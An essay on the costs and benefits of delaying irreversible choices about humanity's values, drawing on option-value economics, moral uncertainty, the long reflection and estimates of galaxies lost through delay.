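# The cost of delaying irreversible choices about values

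## What is value lock-in, and why would anyone want to delay it?

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values shapes the future for so long that nobody can realistically change it. Some philosophers think that new technology, above all advanced artificial intelligence, could make such a state possible for the first time. They propose putting off the choices that might bring it about until people have thought for much longer about what is valuable. But in the meantime people die, suffering continues, resources go to waste, and a catastrophe may strike before anyone has made those choices. How bad the delay is depends on one's moral view and on what exactly is delayed.

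The best available definition of global value lock-in comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and the philosopher William MacAskill uses it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Lock-in happens at a particular time if powerful actors could have ended up with many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. Because the definition depends on how likely change is, lock-in comes in degrees. MacAskill prefers this definition to the more obvious idea of a state that nobody can escape, because that would leave out a dictator who could change course but never will, which is one of the central cases.

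Almost nothing that rulers have tried to make permanent has lasted, which is some reason to doubt that values could be locked in. MacAskill answers that the causes of past change may end. Rulers die, they cannot fix the values of their successors, and inventions, rebellions and foreign rivals upset their plans. Long-lived or digital rulers, designed successors and a single dominant power would remove most of those obstacles. MacAskill's personal guess, which is not based on a model, is that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

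### Two routes to lock-in

One route to lock-in is a world constitution enforced by AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can). Suppose a single state or alliance dominates the world after AGI arrives. It could train an AGI to uphold the constitution and build police and military robots that obey that AGI. It could store copies of the AGI in several places so that one accident can't destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions have drifted, as if the US Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. Two rival powers could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify that the other's machines obey it.

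A government can lock in its values permanently without planning that far ahead at the outset. If it is secure for ten years, it can use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The process could even begin by accident. *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI might gain so large a lead that it became a world government in practice. The paper concludes that any such project should run under an explicitly interim agreement with a fixed date for renegotiation, as the satellite consortium Intelsat once did.

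Space settlement is the other route to lock-in. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. If a settled star system is much easier to defend than to seize, whoever holds it first can keep it indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour the groups that are strongest at launch, and an auction would favour the richest. A more principled scheme might rest on a mistake, which would last just as long. Settlement could also begin early, because MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would power small, near-light-speed probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too. An early start might be decisive even inside the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* raises the concern that a country with a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth could outgrow all the others without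 fighting them.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption about defence, which nobody can test yet. *Carving up the future*, a forum essay, offers a historical parallel. Columbus came back from the Americas in March 1493, and within fifteen months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line that divided the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the land he had reached, and Columbus thought it was Asia. The treaty is a mixed precedent for permanence, since other European powers soon ignored the line but Brazilians still speak Portuguese.

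### The proposal to wait

People want to wait because they fear moral error. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of waiting, argues that if humanity had reached the stars a few hundred years ago, it might have taken slavery along, and that if it left today, it might take factory farming.

The best-known version of the proposal is in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Lock-in can be such a catastrophe. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of "a world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime leaves people no way out. Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases.

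1. Humanity reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low.
2. It then enters the long reflection, a period in which it works out what is valuable before acting irreversibly.
3. Only after that does it set about achieving its potential.

The first phase is demanding because even a low risk adds up over time. In a passage that *What is existential security* quotes, Ord supposes that humanity gets the risk down to 1 percent per century and holds it there. Catastrophe would still arrive after 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

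Because security comes first in this plan, the reflection itself carries very little risk. But according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson object that the phases can't be cleanly separated, because getting rid of nearly all existential risk would already require large, irreversible decisions about world government, human enhancement and space, which the reflection is supposed to prepare for. If they are right, some of the waiting has to happen while the danger is still there.

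Suggested lengths for the long reflection differ by a factor of thousands. Ord suggested centuries or more. Hilary Greaves and co-authors, in a 2019 research agenda for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years. Wei Dai, in a 2019 essay on the difficulty of philosophy, suggested thousands or millions. MacAskill gave two figures in interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). One was 10,000 years of debate among perhaps ten billion people, and the other was perhaps a million years. These are loose suggestions, and AI might shorten all of them. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that a few years of AI-assisted thought could achieve more than a thousand years of thought without AI, and adds that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan.

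MacAskill defends these long periods as short relative to humanity's possible future, like the little time a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years left on Earth, 10,000 years corresponds to about seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years to about a month. If humanity lasts until the stars burn out, in roughly a hundred trillion years, a million years corresponds to about 25 seconds.

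More recently, MacAskill has described the long reflection as one version of a "viatopia". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a halfway stage in which a society has not settled on a destination but is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it. MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims straight at an ideal society, and with what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, which fixes the most urgent problems one by one with no destination in mind. A viatopia would have what is useful for almost any aim, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible and give good arguments a chance to win.

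In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether this was more than a truism. MacAskill conceded that viatopia is mainly a framework for organising thought, but maintained that it changes what one should recommend. One of his examples is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. He calls such a measure "lock-out", a binding decision meant to keep a larger question open. The ban would delay settlement by about 74 years, which is much less to ask of people than a delay of a million years.

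### What three moral views count as a cost

The career comparison is persuasive only if you measure a delay as a share of the whole future. That measure is natural on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter who has it or when they live. People who hold this view need not have a pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. Without one, they consider a delay bad only because of what is lost in the meantime. Stars burn with nobody using their energy, and galaxies drift out of reach as the universe expands. Ord puts the loss from receding galaxies at about one part in five billion per year.

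The harm done by delay looks very different on person-affecting views, which hold that outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, in the simplest version the people alive now. Without a great advance in medicine, all of them would die long before a ten-thousand-year delay ended. If the delay holds up a cure for a disease, or for ageing, people will die whom the cure would have saved, and on these views happy people born later do not make up for those deaths. Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) starts from the interests of people alive now.

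Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. People who hold these views see the suffering that continues during deliberation as a drawback of delay, and many include the suffering of animals. They have a less clear reason to regret a delay in settling space, because settlement might multiply suffering as well as happiness. They may also doubt that reflection would do much to advance their goals. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that a future controlled by careful, compassionate thinkers has already avoided most of the bad outcomes. He sees a greater danger that events will go badly wrong before such people have any say.

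On both person-affecting and suffering-focused views, a remedy does less good if it is delayed. When a cure arrives a century late, some of those who needed it have died and others have spent the century in pain.

### Delaying a technology, its deployment, or a choice of values

Whether delay causes those deaths and that pain depends on what is delayed. A society can delay inventing a technology, delay deploying it, or do both promptly and delay only the irreversible choice of values that the technology makes possible. More people die if it delays research on an anti-ageing drug or keeps the finished drug off the market. But it can put off deciding who owns the Andromeda galaxy without shortening the life of anyone now alive.

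MacAskill's positions show that someone can support some of the three and not others. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill opposes a halt to training more capable AI now, because less scrupulous developers would catch up and accumulated computer chips would make the race faster once the halt broke down. But MacAskill does want to slow down when AI begins to automate AI research, and to leave the star systems alone until 2100. In an earlier interview, MacAskill allows that humanity could fix poverty and other especially bad problems on the way to the long reflection, so poverty need not last through the philosophers' ten thousand years.

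Sometimes the three are hard to separate. If the first AGI project would become a world government, then switching the system on comes close to choosing the world's values, unless the project has committed itself to an interim agreement. Without such an agreement, each year spent choosing values is also a year without whatever medicine the system would have produced.

Most published models of delay, including Bostrom's, are about when to build or launch a technology. The structure of their calculations applies to a delay in choosing values better than their numbers do. Their estimates of lives lost apply only if the delay also holds up cures. Their assumptions about learning may not apply either, because a year's delay could make an AI system safer to launch without teaching anyone anything about ethics.

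### What is learned, lost and risked

In its simplest form the calculation concerns one more year. Let *g* be the proportion by which a further year of thought can be expected to improve the eventual choice. This gain is the option value of waiting: the extra expected value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. Let *c* be the share of value that the year uses up, and *h* the background hazard, meaning the chance per year of a catastrophe while the choice is still unmade. For small numbers, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when

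*g* > *c* + *h*.

The irreversible step also carries a one-off transition risk, such as the danger at the moment of launching a superintelligence. If waiting lowers that risk, the reduction counts as part of *g*.

Delay can mean losing opportunities as well as lives and galaxies. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of work for Forethought, finm (2026) points out that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, just as nobody can insure a house that lightning has already struck. The United States and China might both agree today to share power after an intelligence explosion (rapid, runaway AI progress), since neither can be sure of coming out ahead. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign. These lost bargains count towards *c*. But early deals bind people before they are wise enough to judge the terms, so finm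 would cap the share of future resources that anyone can stake and let the parties void agreements based on a clear misconception.

The moral views differ most on *c*. Even if the background hazard has already fallen to 1 percent per century, or about one in ten thousand per year, it is some 500,000 times larger than the yearly loss from receding galaxies, by Ord's figure. Someone who holds the total view therefore has far more reason to ask how safe it is to wait than how much is lost by waiting. For someone who cares only about people alive now, *c* can be as high as the share of them who die each year, if delaying the choice also delays the cures. In that case, we would have to learn a great deal from a year of moral philosophy to justify the delay.

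## What is gained by keeping an irreversible choice open?

In the inequality *g* > *c* + *h*, the only benefit of waiting is *g*, the proportion by which further thought should improve the choice. Economists worked out how to value this kind of gain by studying land development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public woodland. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the development of wild land more generally. Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced a project's uncertain future benefits with their average, and approved the project if the total was positive. Both papers showed that this method undervalues leaving a forest standing if planners will know more about its value later, because they can still fell it then but can't restore it once it's felled.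 Planners who rely on averages will therefore destroy too many forests.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. Let *P* be the benefit of having the forest in the second period, and *D* the benefit of having the road instead. Nobody knows these figures in the first period, but the planners will know them by the start of the second. If they have left the forest alone, they can then take whichever is larger, so they expect E[max(*P*, *D*)], where E means the average over everything that might happen. The old method credits them with only max(E[*P*], E[*D*]), as if they had to make the second choice in advance. Option value is the difference:

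E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*]).

The gain from keeping the choice open is never negative, because someone who always takes the better of two outcomes does at least as well on average as someone who must choose one beforehand. The gain is zero if nothing the planners could learn would change their decision.

Even a planner who doesn't mind risk has this reason to leave the forest standing. Arrow and Fisher called their concept "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older "option value", which comes from risk aversion and can be negative. Many economists have since dropped the "quasi".

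*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building it now brings an expected profit of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the expected profit is $386 in today's money. The firm gives up a year of sales by waiting, but its expected profit is $86 higher because it avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell. It would make the same decision even if it could fully insure against the price change.

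If the factory costs less than $642, however, the firm should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting then outweigh the risk of a mistake. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this approach in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, which treats a chance to invest like a financial option to buy a share. Fisher argues that their option value is formally the same as the one from 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a later proof by Christian Traeger that the two are distinct but related. The disagreement hardly matters for choices about values, because on either account you gain by waiting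 only if you might learn something and can still act on it.

The theory shows that option value can't be negative, but its size has to be measured. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. Option value was much larger in a survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa. To give up a year in which they could learn more, people implicitly wanted compensation equal to over three-quarters of what they would pay to improve the water. The survey had only 158 respondents.

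Waiting can also do permanent damage. A government that postpones cutting emissions avoids spending money it can't recover, but it may allow irreversible warming. When the delayed choice is about values, *c* includes losses of this kind.

### A choice between two value systems

The planners in economists' models are mostly uncertain about facts, such as next year's price or what a forest contains, while a society choosing its values may not know what it ought to want. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) partly addresses this case by deriving an option value from uncertainty about future preferences. The calculation is much the same for uncertainty about values, as an example with invented numbers shows.

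Suppose a society has to lock in one of two value systems, A or B. It gives A a 60 percent chance of being right and B a 40 percent chance. Locking in the right one is worth 100, and locking in the wrong one is worth 20. If the society has to choose now, it should choose A, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If it waits until it knows the answer for certain, it will get 100, so the option value of waiting is 32.

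Suppose waiting carries a probability *r* of a catastrophe that destroys everything, leaving a value of zero. Waiting is still better if 100 × (1 − *r*) is more than 68, so *r* must be below 32 percent. That limit applies to the total risk over the whole wait, however long it is.

Perfect knowledge is unrealistic, so suppose reflection identifies the right system 80 percent of the time, whichever system that is. A society that follows the result can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, and the highest risk it should accept falls to 19 percent. If it follows the result only half the time, and otherwise locks in A as it would have done anyway, it can expect 76, the average of 84 and 68. The highest risk it should accept is then about 10 percent.

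| What happens during the wait | Expected value of the choice, if no catastrophe occurs | Highest acceptable risk of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Society learns the answer for certain | 100 | 32% |
| Reflection is 80% reliable and society follows it | 84 | 19% |
| Reflection is 80% reliable and society follows it half the time | 76 | about 10% |
| Reflection is 60% reliable | 68 | 0% |

Reflection has value for this decision only if it is reliable enough to overturn the current favourite. In the last row, reflection is right 60 percent of the time, but the society already thinks A is 60 percent likely to be the better system. If reflection favours B, the two systems become equally likely, and the society has no reason to give up A.

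How much a wrong choice would lose matters as much as the reliability. If the wrong system were worth 90 instead of 20, choosing now would yield 96, and waiting would justify a risk of at most 4 percent, even if it brought perfect knowledge. So anyone who favors a long and dangerous wait must believe that a wrong choice would lose a large part of the future's value.

### What moral learning depends on

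Delay gains us nothing if nothing can resolve our ignorance, as the OECD chapter notes for forests. The information also has to come from waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the 1974 result assumes knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption may fail for values. People can read philosophy without settling another star system, but they may not find out what life in a settled one is like until somebody tries it. Where that is so, people would learn more from a small, reversible trial than from waiting.

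Reflection also has to make progress. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) examine what such progress is worth. They define moral information as anything that ought to change how strongly you believe a fundamental moral claim, whether an argument, an intuition or an experience. In one example, the head of a foundation can give $10 million to either a malaria charity or a campaign for cage-free hens. The malaria grant would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. The foundation's head is 99 percent sure that better conditions for hens have no moral value, but if that is wrong, the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy years. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 healthy years, so on present beliefs the money should go to the malaria charity.

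Learning the truth would probably not change this decision, but there is a 1 percent chance that it would redirect the money and gain another 3.7 million years, so the information is worth 37,000 years on average. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude that the foundation should be willing to spend up to 27 percent of a fixed budget to get it. The figure falls to 18.5 percent if the weight of philosophical argument is right 90 percent of the time, and to 2.9 percent if it is right 75 percent of the time. At 70 percent it is zero, because the foundation would still choose the malaria charity even if the arguments favored the hens.

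This is a steep drop for a modest loss of reliability, and nobody knows how reliable moral philosophy is. The book suggests looking at your own record: how long you have studied a question, how often you have changed your mind, and how much difference the changes made. Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence rather than learning. The book accepts that people often overreact to new moral arguments, but replies that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should. Both points seem right, so the record is hard to interpret, because it shows how often you changed your mind but not how many of those changes were corrections.

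Another of the book's examples measures the value of moral information in years. Sophie is choosing between a legal career that would help her family and aid work that would save strangers. She is 95 percent confident that her family matters a hundred times more, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that everyone matters equally. On these numbers, she should be willing to give up to about sixteen years of a forty-year career to learn which is true, though she might learn most of what she needs in the first few. Similarly, even if the choice of values is important enough to justify ten thousand years of reflection, most of the useful thinking might be over in the first hundred.

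Finally, whoever is in charge has to act on what people have learned. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are fairly optimistic about this. They credit Locke with influencing the American Revolution and Mill with influencing the movement for women's suffrage. They also mention Marx and communism, but that example is stronger evidence that philosophers influence societies than that societies follow the philosophers who are right.

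In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that we should let our descendants decide whether to settle space only if they would improve on us in their values, their understanding of the consequences, or their willingness and ability to act together for moral reasons. To call off settlement, they would have to reach a fairly high standard in all three, because a single group that went ahead could undo everyone else's restraint. Leaving the decision to descendants who are only slightly wiser than us might therefore make no difference.

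In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the more hopeful possibility that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and would want to bring it about. If so, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future, provided those conditions were in place first.

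### Does option value fail when people most need it?

In 2013 Nick Bostrom argued that if we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, we should make sure that humanity survives with the power and wisdom to work them out. MacAskill added in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out later. Together, these points make a case for preventing extinction even if we don't know whether the future will be good, because extinction would permanently end our chance to reconsider.

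Critics reply that the people who most needed to reconsider would be the least likely to do so. In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a 2019 master's thesis, S. T. Rozendal notes that a future society can change course only if it is both able and motivated to do so. Such a society would probably have a good future anyway, and Lukas Gloor expects the same of one run by careful, compassionate thinkers. The futures people fear are those of societies with great power but little wisdom or coordination. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a forum essay that collects several versions of the objection, asks why a world would be dystopian if its inhabitants were capable of careful reflection and joint action.

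Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers. They suppose that careful reflection is equally likely to lead us to a view focused on preventing bad things or to a more balanced one, and that good and indifferent actors are equally likely to control the future. On the first view, settling space is worth −100 under indifferent actors and −10 under good ones. On the balanced view, it is worth −5 under indifferent actors and 100 under good ones. If the future actors have the option of staying at home, good actors would use it if the first view were right, which raises the −10 to zero. Indifferent actors would settle space regardless, so the −100 stays. The average over the four cases improves only from −3.75 to −1.25.

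Burri (2019), in *The Option Value of Life*, uses Dixit and Pindyck's approach to argue that a patient with a progressive illness can have good reason to go on living even when the outlook is poor, because the symptoms may turn out to be mild. Her argument assumes that the patient will be able to limit the harm if they are severe, which a civilisation controlled by indifferent rulers could not do.

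The objection is good, but some option value remains. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the amount "fairly moderate". In their model, where the value of the future most likely falls between −0.9 and 0.9, option value comes to 0.07. They expect more if our doubts about the future are mainly moral, and none if we mainly doubt that later people will be altruistic. Gloor grants that even thoughtful descendants would have some risks left to reduce, and that they might discover facts that change which risks look worst.

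More importantly, the objection is about preserving humanity's existence, not postponing lock-in. One commenter on the forum essay complained that its title would make readers think keeping options open never works. Another pointed out that avoiding a bad lock-in, unlike avoiding extinction, looks worthwhile whether the future is good or bad on average.

Preventing extinction keeps people alive, but a tyrant could still lock in terrible values the following year. In many of the futures where option value fails, people survive but lose the choice. Successfully postponing lock-in prevents that loss for as long as the postponement lasts. One argument in the forum essay even supports delaying space settlement. Anthony DiGiovanni warns that if people settle space before they have reflected enough, the distances between civilisations could make it very hard for them to coordinate on any moral priority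 afterwards.

Part of the objection still applies, because keeping a choice open doesn't make anyone use it well. Two societies might both postpone the choice between A and B. The first would follow reflection that is 80 percent reliable, so it gains 16 by waiting. The second has rulers who will impose the wrong system whatever anyone learns. It gets 20 whether it chooses now or later, so waiting adds nothing for the society that needed more help.

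Waiting can make the choice worse. Fisher's proof that option value is never negative assumes that the second decision maximises the same benefits as the first. If today's leaders hand the decision to successors with worse values, the proof no longer applies. In the example, choosing now gives a 60 percent chance of locking in the right system. If later rulers are less likely than that to choose correctly, the society should choose now, even if waiting is perfectly safe.

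Waiting can also lead to something worse than losing everything. The forum essay concedes that avoiding lock-in isn't always good, since a mediocre lock-in might prevent a worse one. If the danger during the wait is a cruel regime worth −100 instead of a catastrophe worth zero, the acceptable risk with 80 percent reliable reflection falls from 19 percent to just under 9 percent. Anyone who proposes postponing the choice therefore has to explain how people will keep such a regime from taking over while they think.

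### People who expect to learn nothing

Someone who is certain that A is right has no moral reason to wait for more evidence. In their view, choosing A now is worth 100, and reflection could only lead society to a worse choice. Someone who is less than certain may also have no reason to wait. At 90 percent confidence in A, choosing A now is worth 92, and gaining perfect knowledge would justify a risk of up to 8 percent. Reflection that is 80 percent reliable would justify no risk, because A would still be more likely to be right even if the result favoured B.

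But the committed believer may have another reason to want a delay if society is about to lock in B, an outcome the believer values at 20. Reflection that is 80 percent reliable would bring society round to A four times out of five, raising the believer's expected value to 84. If society is about to lock in A, the same delay lowers it from 100 to 84. A believer's support for waiting may therefore depend on which side is winning, and an agreement to wait could lose that support as soon as the other side takes the lead.

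Even people who are certain about morality still have many facts to learn. A person who is sure that only suffering and happiness matter still needs to know which animals and machines can feel them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe a case in which you care only about X, while your descendants will care equally about X, Y and Z. Your descendants might still produce more X than you would, because they will know much more about how to produce it.

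Probably no one is entitled to this much certainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord observe that every past generation committed great wrongs because of false moral views, and that it would be very surprising if ours were the first to get even the broad outline right. That is a good reason to distrust the moral consensus of an age, but a weaker reason to distrust a particular view, because some people in the past opposed slavery and were right to be confident.

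Moral anti-realists, who believe that there are no moral truths independent of what people value, may also gain from waiting. Gloor argues in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that they can be wrong about their own "idealized values", meaning what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. If there is a definite answer to what you would conclude after careful reflection, you can discover it, and the calculation for A and B works as before, with the 60 percent as your credence that you would end up endorsing A.

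But there may be no definite answer. Gloor suggests that a person's values could be "under-defined", meaning that they could turn out very different depending on which arguments came first, who else was in the room, or how an adviser phrased things. Suppose that if you repeated your reflection under different conditions, you would end up with A in 60 percent of the runs and B in the other 40 percent, and that no run is more authoritative than another. Then waiting can't reveal which of the two is correct, because there is no fact about it. It is also unclear why locking in B should count as a mistake worth only 20, when you would have been satisfied with B had you read the same books in a different order. Reflection might still rule out a third system that you would reject on every run. After that, Gloor thinks, people have to form convictions partly by deciding what to stand for, and they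 would still have to decide however long they waited.

Gloor therefore sees no single correct moment to stop reflecting. People with firm convictions gain little from further thought, and those with the firmest convictions gain nothing. More open-minded people may gain a lot, but even they must eventually start forming convictions, or their reflection will never produce a result. Gloor's test for whether to reflect now is essentially the same as Bernanke's. It compares the value of getting clearer about your values with what you give up by not acting on your present ones.

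So far this section has considered one person's values, but a society that postpones lock-in keeps the choice open for everybody. An anti-realist has no guarantee that other people's idealised values will resemble their own. One commenter on the forum essay argued that option value works best when the options are your own, and worried that thoughtful humans might still endorse harsh retribution or accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness. The commenter imagined machines whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, and which first reflect at length on whether to make them green or blue. Someone who expects to disagree that deeply with the rest of humanity gains from a delay only if it gives them some influence over the eventual choice, or if the others are likely to change their basic values.

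## How much is lost if the use of space and its resources waits?

A society that puts off its choice of values may also have to put off settling space, because a claim to a distant star could be permanent. Meanwhile most of the universe goes unused, and that waste is part of *c*, the yearly cost of waiting. In the best-known estimate of this waste, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that the unused resources could have supported about 10²⁹ lives for every second of delay.

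The calculation covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so all the stars together could support 10⁵⁵. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, and simulating a person's surroundings shouldn't take much more. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people alive at any one time. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

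Anyone who doubts that a computer simulation can have a life worth living will reject this figure, so Bostrom also gives one for biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades, so whether settlement happens at all matters far more than when. By this reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, since ten million years is at most 1 percent of a usable future that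 lasts at least a billion years.

The number of people the future could hold does not affect how delay compares with other risks to that future. If the supercluster could hold a thousand times more people, a second's delay would lose a thousand times more lives, but so would a catastrophe or a wrong choice of values. The absolute number still matters when comparing delay with something outside that future, such as what the same money could do in a hospital today. It also means that, on the total view, a delay that teaches nobody anything and makes nobody safer is very bad. But a society deciding how long to reflect is weighing two effects on the same future, so it needs to know what share of that future is lost with each year of waiting.

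### The share lost each year

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out this share from the expansion of space. Because the expansion is accelerating, there are galaxies that even light leaving Earth today will never reach. Ord calls the part of space that we can still reach or influence the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius, in terms of where those galaxies are now, is about 16.5 billion light years. (Some versions of the calculation use 16.7 billion, which makes no difference here.)

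Leaving a year later reduces the distance a traveller can reach by about one light year. Because the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius, shortening a radius of *R* light years by one light year removes about 3/*R* of the volume. With *R* at 16.5 billion, that is one part in 5.5 billion, which rounds to the one part in five billion given earlier. Slower ships lose nearly the same share, because at a tenth of the speed of light, the reachable radius and the distance lost to a year's delay are both a tenth as large.

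The table applies this rate to some of the delays that people have proposed. The figures from a million years upwards are Ord's own.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about one part in five billion |
| Until 2100 | about one part in 70 million |
| 1,000 years | less than one part in five million |
| 10,000 years | about one part in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
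| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 galaxies |

About three galaxies become unreachable each year, so waiting a thousand years would lose about three thousand. That is a tiny share of what is available, and even a slight improvement would outweigh it. Ord gives the example of faster spacecraft. Reachable volume grows as the cube of speed, so ships that travel at 11 percent of light speed can reach a third more volume than ships that travel at 10 percent. It would be worth waiting a billion years for the faster ships if that were the only way to get them.

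A cruder argument, which EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* credits to Paul Christiano, gives a similar answer. The universe has existed for about ten billion years, so we shouldn't expect natural processes to destroy much more than one part in ten billion of its value per year. On its own this would be only a starting guess, but the rate calculated from the universe's expansion is just twice as high.

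The 3/*R* formula counts a galaxy as saved if anybody ever reaches it. The date of arrival might matter too, because stars keep shining and earlier settlers can collect more of their light. The amount settlers can collect then depends on volume multiplied by the time remaining, which grows as the fourth power of the radius. A year's delay loses a fraction 4/*R* of that amount, where *R* is the distance in light years they can travel before the useful period ends. Even if *R* were only five billion light years, the loss would be less than one part in a billion.

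The starlight lost by waiting may not matter much. Stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while Ord points out that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. If a civilisation could use even a modest part of that energy, the light that escaped before it arrived would be a small loss in comparison.

Competition would increase the loss from delay. Suppose civilisations arise an average of *D* light years apart, all expand at a fraction *f* of the speed of light, and keep whatever they reach first. Neighbours who start together will meet halfway. If one starts a year late, the meeting point shifts towards it by *f*/2 light years, and it loses about 3*f*/*D* of its territory. With a billion light years between civilisations and ships close to light speed, the loss is about one part in 300 million for each year of delay, some seventeen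 times the rate without competitors. The loss would reach one part in a million per year only if civilisations were about three million light years apart, little more than the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. The formula is unreliable at that range because it ignores how galaxies are arranged.

Nobody knows whether such neighbours exist. If they do, the territory they take isn't necessarily wasted, because the total view counts the well-being of whoever lives there.

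### If the expansion slows down

The calculation also assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, as in the standard cosmological model. Recent evidence has made this less certain. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) reports that galaxy distances measured by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, combined with other data, suggest that dark energy is changing, at a statistical significance above three sigma. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) find compelling evidence that it is decaying, and in one model they examine, the universe may eventually collapse. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey also don't quite fit the standard model.

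The future of the universe's expansion is not settled. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reports that the evidence for acceleration has withstood a recent challenge. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a collapse of the universe as a remote possibility.

Fading dark energy would probably reduce the loss from waiting. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating for good, galaxies would no longer move permanently out of reach, and Ord's limit on how many we can ever visit would disappear. A collapse of the universe would impose a deadline, but even if it came in ten billion years, a thousand-year wait would use up only one ten-millionth of the time left. Waiting would be harder to justify if dark energy instead grew stronger and eventually tore everything apart, down to atoms. A civilisation might then have much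 less time than the standard model allows.

### Does the end of the future move too?

A delay can cost something even if no galaxy moves out of reach, because it may leave less time to enjoy the best period. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve whose height, *v*, is the value humanity produces at each moment. The area under the curve, from now until humanity's end, is the total value of the future. A delay of *d* years inserts a stretch of that length at today's height, *v*₀, and shifts the rest of the curve to the right.

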